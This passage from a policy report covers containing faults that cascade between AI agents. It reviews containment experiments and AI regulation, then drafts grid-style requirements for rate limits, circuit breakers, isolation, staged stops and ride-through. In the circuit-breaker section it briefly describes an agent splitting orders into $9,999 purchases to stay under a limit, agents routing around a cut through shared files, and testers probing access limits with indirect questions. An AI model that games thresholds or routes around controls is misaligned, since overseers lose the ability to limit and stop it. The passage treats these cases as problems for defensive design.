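One test used a smart-home service with three agents and a corrupted schedule. By the time a late alert arrived, 15 of 81 tasks had used the schedule and seven wrong lamp commands had gone out. Without containment, 13 more wrong commands followed. Blocking the schedule at its source prevented none of the 13, because the assistant had already read it. Blocking every device command stopped all 13, but also stopped the ten correct commands from an unrelated agent. Both versions of Airlock stopped the 13 wrong commands while letting the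 ten correct ones through.

Containment did not repair the assistant, however. The bad schedule was already in its memory, so none of its answers were correct after the late alert. The optimised cut let it keep giving wrong answers because the researchers had not listed answers among the protected actions. Whoever sets up such a system has to decide beforehand which actions need protection.

The main comparison used workflows of seven agents, spread over three sites. The baselines were the built-in controls of LangGraph and of A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents:

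| Control | Runs with no faulty action after the alert | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

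Returning to a checkpoint eventually completed the work, but it ran 111 tasks again and repeated 25 actions that affected the outside world. Repeating an action is harmless if it switches on a lamp, but not if it makes a payment. The two versions of Airlock differed most when faulty agents kept creating new tasks. In that case, full quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work and the optimised cut kept all of it.

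Zhan and colleagues also tested the meeting-room agents with real lamps in 161 runs. In the runs with Airlock, no wrong lamp command or room announcement took effect after an alert. When the corrupted booking affected the main planner, the optimised cut let a separate assistant answer five of six questions correctly, while full quarantine kept that assistant from answering.

These results depend on identifying the faulty output, which the researchers did for Airlock in the main comparisons. Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in a separate test, but those faults all involved agents exceeding their permissions or time limits. An agent that misreads a chart does neither, so Airlock would need another system to detect the error, perhaps one that compares claims, as Xie and colleagues' does.

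### From a few agents to an open population

None of these experiments involved a large population. OrchestraBench used one agent to stand in for several, and *From Spark to Fire* used small teams with fixed connections. Zhan and colleagues stress-tested a workflow with 63 agents. At the largest setting, the central program received the records between 52 and 91 seconds late, after many faulty actions had already happened. In 21 of the 22 stress-test runs, at least one faulty action happened after the alert. However, Airlock never falsely reported that it had contained a fault. The researchers suggest dividing the record-keeping among several coordinators, which may solve the problem of handling so many records.

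More computing power would not make Airlock work between agents run by different companies. The method assumes that every message and action passes through its own control programs, and that agents do not actively try to evade them. A company can enforce the first condition for its own agents but not for a supplier's agent that runs on the supplier's computers, and the records end where that agent takes over.

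Research on open populations still consists of proposals and scenarios. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes imagined cases, including one in which trading agents in an electricity market follow one another and make prices unstable. Such scenarios show how a failure might arise, but not how likely it is or whether a breaker would stop it.

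Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, summarise a workshop of 30 experts who wanted developers to analyse possible cascades before deployment. They warn that there may be too many interacting parts for human analysts to follow, so the analysis may need help from AI. They also point out that the records needed to trace an error can expose private information. A medical agent's log, for example, may contain details about patients. Tracing an error from a hospital's agent to an insurer's and then to a pharmacy's would require all three organisations to share at least enough of their logs to show which data each agent had read.

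## Draft requirements for AI agents on the model of the grid standards

Airlock and the other defences that researchers have tested on AI agents are optional. AI law is much more general, and most of it lets companies decide how much protection is enough.

### What already applies to agents

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that only orders office supplies probably would not.

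The act's robustness rule, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from contact with other systems. Developers may meet this rule with backups or fail-safe plans. They must also declare the system's accuracy and how they measured it, but the article sets no minimum.

The human oversight rule in the European Commission's *Article 14* is easier to check. The people in charge of a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. An inspector could test this by pressing the button. But the provision sets no time limit for stopping, does not define a safe state, and does not mention work that an agent has already handed to other agents.

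A passage in the act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, comes closest to describing a relay. It suggests that a system might interrupt itself when it operates outside "certain predetermined boundaries". But a recital explains the law without adding a duty, and this one lets the developer set the boundaries. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the robustness rule into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the company has completed and recorded robustness tests. That check confirms that the tests took place, but not that the system did well in them.

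These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed above, sixteen months later than planned. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the delay is meant to allow time to finish the technical standards and set up the national authorities. Those standards could supply the numbers the act lacks.

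Singapore's advice is more specific but not binding. The country's digital ministry launched it in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and its media and technology regulator updated it in May. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rate limits on agents' use of tools and alerts when an agent repeats a call too often, though it does not specify how many calls are too many. It also recommends refusing an action by default if the person who should approve it cannot be reached.

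The framework's case studies do describe fixed limits. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, has an agent that fills in security questionnaires and reviews its own answers. If an answer still fails the checks after three rounds, the software ends the run. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to pay salaries. Before each monthly payroll, the company caps the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything above the cap. An auditor could check either limit, but each company chose its own.

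In its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST, the US federal standards institute, promises voluntary guidelines, open protocols and research on how agents can prove their identity. Its February 2026 outline contains no limits or tests. *Agentic AI*, on the legal blog Inside Global Tech, lists recent commentary on agents from the British, French and Spanish data protection authorities.

| Text | Binding? | Number or test |
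|---|---|---|
| AI Act, robustness | From December 2027 for listed uses | Developers declare accuracy, with no minimum |
| AI Act, stopping | From December 2027 for listed uses | A stop function that an inspector can try, with no time limit |
| Singapore's framework | No | Recommends thresholds and tests, without values |
| NIST's initiative | No | None in the February 2026 outline |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Yes, for investment firms | Stress test at twice peak volume, alerts within five seconds |

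Like PRC-006, the AI Act assigns duties to specific parties and requires some evidence, but unlike it, the Act doesn't specify a disturbance that systems must be designed to handle or the limits they must stay within during it. Two companies could therefore test against very different disturbances and both report that their systems are resilient.

The five drafts below are this report's own construction. No regulator has proposed them, and their numbers are illustrative.

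### Draft 1: rate limits with priority shedding

This draft applies to companies that run a service used by many other companies' agents, such as a payment system or a language model. Overload is the agent failure that most resembles a shortage of power, so the draft follows PRC-006 closely. "Tested capacity" means the number of requests a second that the service completed in its last test. In full, the draft reads:

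1. The operator must measure, at least once a second, how long a new request would wait before the service starts work on it.
2. The operator must limit each customer's request rate, counting all of that customer's agents together. It must rank requests as essential, ordinary or deferrable. Essential requests may take up at most 30% of tested capacity.
3. The design event is a surge of new requests to any level up to 150% of tested capacity, lasting 60 seconds. The mix of priorities stays the same, and agents resend each refused request three times, one second apart.
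4. During the surge, no accepted request may wait more than three seconds, and the service may not refuse essential requests. From the 30th second until the surge ends, the service must complete requests at 60% of tested capacity or more. It must accept all requests again within three minutes of the end of the surge, without manual help.
5. The operator must run this test every 12 months at 110%, 125% and 150% of tested capacity, and before any change to the priorities or shedding settings takes effect.
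6. The operator must keep the settings, the dated test logs and a record of all real shedding for three years.
7. If waits exceed three seconds in a real event, the operator must find the cause within 30 days and correct it within 90.

Suppose two services can each complete 1,000 requests a second. In the largest test, 1,500 arrive each second: 300 essential, 600 ordinary and 600 deferrable. Both services are set to refuse deferrable requests when the wait reaches 0.5 seconds, and ordinary ones when it reaches 1.5 seconds. Refusing a request uses no capacity. Service A acts one second after the wait reaches a threshold. Service B, which smooths its measurements to avoid false alarms, acts after ten seconds.

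The queue grows by 500 requests a second, so the wait grows by half a second every second:

| | Service A | Service B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses deferrable requests from | 2 s | 11 s | |
| Refuses ordinary requests from | Never | 13 s | |
| Longest wait | 1.0 s | 5.5 s | 3 s |
| Completed once the queue has cleared | 900 a second | 300 a second | At least 600 a second |
| Result | Pass | Fail | |

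Service B fails both tests. By the time it refuses its first request, the wait is already well past the second threshold, so two seconds later it also refuses ordinary requests, even though refusing the deferrable ones would have been enough. The island in the earlier example similarly shed 21% of its load when it was 13% short of generation. An auditor who compared only the thresholds and priorities would find no difference between the two services.

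The 60% minimum works like the upper frequency curve in PRC-006, which stops planners from shedding too much load. It is fairly lenient: at 110% of capacity, Service A refuses 440 deferrable requests a second when refusing 100 would be enough, and still passes because it completes 660. An 80% minimum would force the operator to divide the deferrable requests into smaller blocks.

Readmitting deferrable requests too quickly can overload Service A again. Suppose demand has been back at 800 requests a second for a few seconds, 320 of them deferrable. Agents are still resending the refused requests, so if Service A readmits them all at once, it receives 1,760 requests in the next second. The wait passes 0.5 seconds and the service starts refusing deferrable requests again, much as relays in northern California disconnected customers a second time in August 1996. Readmitting a fifth of the deferrable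 requests every ten seconds avoids this.

The main objection is that agents have no common signal like frequency, which lets a relay in any substation detect that the whole interconnection is short of power. A payment system's queue, for example, gives no information about a database elsewhere.

This rules out a single trigger for all agents, but the draft does not need one. Each service has to protect only itself, and its waiting time rises when demand exceeds capacity, just as frequency falls when demand exceeds generation. Frequency does not reveal every danger on a grid either, as the high voltages in Spain in 2025 showed. The objection is much stronger for errors in content, such as a misread chart, because they do not increase waiting times.

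### Draft 2: circuit breakers between agents

The second draft requirement covers agents that fail or give wrong answers. A gateway, a program outside the agents that carries their messages, stops using an agent once too many of its calls fail or too many of its answers conflict with a trusted record. A company might check an agent's invoices against the company's order book.

| Part | Draft 2 |
|---|---|
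| Measured variable | Share of calls that fail, and share of sampled outputs that contradict a trusted record |
| Design event | One agent fails every call, then in a separate test answers every call with plausible but wrong data |
| Performance envelope | The breaker opens within 50 failed calls or wrong outputs in 95% of runs, and opens by mistake no more than once in 90 days on average |
| Test | Plant both faults in a copy of the system, 100 times each, and replay normal work to count false trips |
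| Interval | Every six months, and after a change of model or tools |
| Evidence | Thresholds, sampling rate, test results and a log of every trip |
| Duty holder | The company that runs the gateway |

Both limits in the envelope are necessary because a more sensitive breaker also makes more mistakes, like a relay. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs a day and the gateway compares a random sample with the record, in batches of 20. The comparison catches every wrong output it samples but also flags 1% of correct ones. If the fault starts with a new batch, the results are:

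| Setting | Opens within 50 wrong outputs | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 10%, open after two mismatches in a batch | 97% of runs | 12 days |
| Sample 10%, open after three | 89% of runs | 200 days |
| Sample 20%, open after three | Over 99% of runs | 100 days |

Only the last setting passes, and it needs twice as many comparisons and a record to compare with. Companies have such records for payments and stock levels, but not for most advice, plans or summaries.

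Unlike electricity, agents may also adapt to the thresholds or find a way around a cut. The stock-keeping agent in the Gradient Institute's example adapted to a threshold by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. An agent that can no longer message another might leave it a note in a shared file without intending to evade a control.

Placing the breaker where the agent cannot change it helps prevent workarounds. IMDA advises companies to block a tool through access controls instead of telling the agent not to use it. If only the gateway holds the credentials for making payments, an agent that tries to pay through another agent must still go through the gateway. Limits should also apply to the total for a task or an owner, so that an agent cannot avoid them by splitting an order.

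Tomašev and colleagues would also withhold the details of monitoring from the agents so that the agents cannot game it. A public standard can still state the performance envelope while only the company and its auditor know the exact thresholds.

The test should include attempts to get around the breaker. IMDA describes how Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested the limits on data access in a property company's agents. Its testers logged in to seven accounts with different rights and asked increasingly indirect questions about areas each account was not allowed to see. They compared the answers with those given to authorised users. Such a test can reveal leaks but cannot prove that none remain, so this objection still partly holds wherever agents can reach the open internet.

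### Draft 3: groups that keep working alone

An island survives if it has enough generation for its own demand. Similarly, a group of agents that loses its links needs its own data and credentials, and access to a model.

| Part | Draft 3 |
|---|---|
| Measured variable | Share of its essential tasks that each group completes correctly |
| Design event | One group loses every link to the others for four hours |
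| Performance envelope | The group completes at least 90% of its essential tasks, no message crosses the cut, and reconnection causes no repeated or conflicting payments, orders or deletions |
| Test | Cut the links in a copy of the system, then in the real one at a quiet hour |
| Interval | Every 12 months, and when a group starts to depend on a new outside service |
| Evidence | A list of what each group depends on, the test results and a record of conflicts after reconnection |
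| Duty holder | The company that runs the groups |

The list of dependencies may be the most useful part. In October 2025, AWS's reliance on its Virginia region locked out some database customers worldwide. A test that blocked each region's links to the others would have exposed that reliance.

Reconnecting groups of agents can be as difficult as reconnecting islands in a grid. Suppose a retailer has 100 units of a product and two groups of agents selling it, one for each region. The link between the groups fails, and customers in each region order 80 units. If both groups keep selling from the same stock record, they sell 160 units, 60 more than the retailer has. If each group has an allocation of 50, neither oversells, but together they turn away 60 orders, some of which the retailer might have filled by restocking. An operator has to choose between these rules before the groups separate,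 just as a grid planner decides in advance which feeders to disconnect.

Some companies already restrict links between groups of agents. According to IMDA, the drug company MSD by default keeps agents built into a supplier's software within that software, because nobody has fully tested how they would behave across several platforms. That limits how far a failure can spread, but the draft also requires each group to keep working.

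Simulations may not predict what agents do. Engineers know the equations for a generator, but an agent can respond differently to the same input. IMDA warns that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially as agents interact.

Operators of agents have an advantage over grid operators here, because a company can copy its software and cut the copy's links as often as it likes. Repeating the test deals with much of the randomness. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is:

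chance = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A system that fails in 5% of runs would get through 59 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time, so 59 clean runs are good evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Equally good evidence that it is below 1% takes 299 clean runs.

These figures hold only for the model, tasks and kind of cut tested, and a model update can immediately make them obsolete. Reid and colleagues recommend simulations, staged tests, studies of real operating records and deliberate attacks on the system. The draft follows the staged approach by testing first on a copy of the system. This would still miss a fault that all the groups share because they run on the same model.

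### Draft 4: the narrowest stop acts first

Operators can stop a faulty agent by withdrawing one permission, pausing the agent, pausing its group or halting the whole system. Relay coordination suggests using the narrowest stop first and giving each wider one a longer delay, so that it acts only if the narrower ones have failed.

| Part | Draft 4 |
|---|---|
| Measured variable | Time from an alert to each stop, and number of healthy agents stopped |
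| Design event | An alert about one agent, tested with all stops working, with the narrowest stop disabled, and as a false alarm |
| Performance envelope | With all stops working, the agent loses only the permission concerned. With the narrowest disabled, the agent pauses within three seconds and its group keeps working. After a false alarm, a person can restore the agent within 15 minutes and has a list of its unfinished actions |
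| Test | Trigger all three cases in a copy of the system, including work that the agent has delegated |
| Interval | Every six months, and after any change to the delays or to the links between agents |
| Evidence | The delays and the reasons for them, test logs and a record of every real stop |
| Duty holder | The company that runs the platform on which the agents work |

Suppose each stop takes half a second to carry out, and a faulty purchasing agent places four wrong orders a second:

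| Stop | Delay before it starts | Wrong orders by the time it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw permission to order | None | 2 |
| Pause the agent | 2 s | 10 |
| Pause its group | 10 s | 42 |

Stopping everything at once would also limit the damage to two orders, but it would interrupt every healthy agent. If even ten wrong orders are too many, the company can shorten the delays or require a person's approval before an order goes out. The right delay depends on how much damage the action could do and whether anyone can reverse it. IMDA suggests matching the response to the risk, from a scheduled review to an immediate halt, but gives no response times.

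False stops can seriously harm people who depend on an agent. If an agent that orders medicines for a hospital stops halfway through its list, the staff may not know which orders it has placed, whereas a household in a blackout knows that the power is off. The harm may also grow over time. IMDA warns that workers could lose basic skills as agents take over their tasks, and some may then be unable to do the work by hand.

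This is a good reason to test for false stops, just as the grid standard for remedial action schemes requires tests for accidental operation. The draft limits the effect of a false alarm to one permission or one agent and requires a list of unfinished actions so that staff can take over. Operators could also require two of three independent detectors to agree before halting the whole system, though detectors built on the same model could all be wrong at once. If an agent's sudden stop could injure someone, the company should also have to define the "safe state" that the AI Act mentions. In some cases, that might mean finishing the current task and then refusing new ones.

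Removing the stops would not protect these users. The hospital would still lose its agent if an uncontrolled failure reached it, probably with less warning and without the list.

### Draft 5: ride-through for agents

Many companies tell their agents to switch to a backup provider when a language model stops responding. If they all use similar rules, a brief fault at one provider can send all their traffic to another at once. The data centres in Virginia that left the grid after three voltage dips had similar controls.

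| Part | Draft 5 |
|---|---|
| Measured variable | Share of a company's traffic that moves between providers each minute |
| Design event | The main provider fails for 20 seconds, three times in two minutes, and later for ten minutes |
| Performance envelope | No traffic moves during the short failures. In the long one, at most 10% of normal traffic moves each minute, and the return is equally gradual |
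| Test | Block the main provider at the company's own gateway |
| Interval | Every 12 months, and after a change of provider or switching rule |
| Evidence | The switching rules, the name of the backup provider and the test logs |
| Duty holder | Any company whose agents normally send one provider more than 100 requests a second |

Suppose 40 companies each send 250 requests a second to the same provider, 10,000 in all. All have the same backup, which can handle 12,000 requests a second and already receives 9,000 from its own customers. If every company switches after three errors, the backup receives 19,000 requests a second, 58% more than it can handle. Its own customers then get errors too, and their agents may switch to a third provider.

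Under the draft, the 20-second failures move no traffic to the backup. In the ten-minute failure, another 1,000 requests a second move each minute, so the backup reaches its limit after three minutes. Ride-through gives the main provider time to recover and the backup time to add servers or start the priority shedding in Draft 1, but it does not create capacity. The waiting agents get less done, and some urgent work may need an exemption. The exemptions would need a cap, because 40 companies could otherwise call all their traffic urgent.

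The draft must not keep a faulty agent running. It applies when a provider fails, and any stop under Draft 4 overrides it.

But no single operator sees the whole population of agents. Each of the 40 companies knows about its own 250 requests a second, but not that the other 39 have chosen the same backup. On the grid, planning coordinators study the combined effect of many companies' equipment. AI agents have no equivalent coordinators.

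The limit on switching still works. If no company moves more than 10% of its traffic in a minute, all of them together cannot move more than 10% of their combined traffic, however many there are. This holds only for the companies the rule covers, so a size threshold set too high could leave much of the traffic free to move at once. NERC faces the same problem with small data centres.

Deciding whether the backup is large enough requires data from many customers. Providers could ask customers which backup they use and report the totals to a regulator, much as NERC's draft standards would make data centres report their settings. The regulator would also need to know who owns which agents. IMDA recommends that each company keep a central register. Tomašev and colleagues go further and propose giving every agent in a shared market an unforgeable identity tied to a verified legal owner. That would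 make the totals easier to check, but someone would still have to run the register and study whether the backup is large enough.

### Which drafts could bind now

| Draft | Could it bind now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rate limits and shedding | Yes, for large shared services | Agreed rules on which requests are essential |
| 2. Circuit breakers | Yes for failed calls, and for wrong content where a trusted record exists | A general measure of wrong content |
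| 3. Isolated groups | Only on one company's platform | Control over other companies' links and agents |
| 4. Coordinated stops | Only on one company's platform | A way to halt work delegated to other companies |
| 5. Ride-through | Yes, for each company's own switching | Data on how many companies share a backup |

Draft 1 is the easiest to enforce. Operators can already measure waiting times, reproduce a surge and count refused requests. The rule would also protect a service whatever caused the surge, so a regulator would not have to decide which customers are using AI agents. The AI Act is a poor place for the rule, because a payment system can be vulnerable to agents without containing any AI. Rules on the reliability of payment or cloud services would suit it better.

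The half of Draft 2 that deals with failed calls is almost as simple, but the other half needs a measurement that does not exist for most of what agents produce. A regulator could start with payments, orders and changes to official records, where an independent record is usually available. Extending the rule to all of an agent's output would mostly test the checking program, because there would be no agreed answer to compare the output with.

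Drafts 3 and 4 depend on control over every link and every stop. A company has that control on its own platform, and a regulator could require both drafts there, perhaps starting where a failure could endanger people. Contracts between companies could require a supplier to halt delegated work within a set time, but an auditor would need access to both companies' systems to test whether it does. The AI Act's stop provision could be a legal basis for Draft 4 in high-risk uses if the technical standards added time limits and a test.

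Draft 5 could bind each company now, because blocking a provider at the company's own gateway is an easy test to run. The missing data is easier to obtain than a measure of wrong content, since providers can count requests and customers can name their backups. But a regulator would first need the power to make them report this data.
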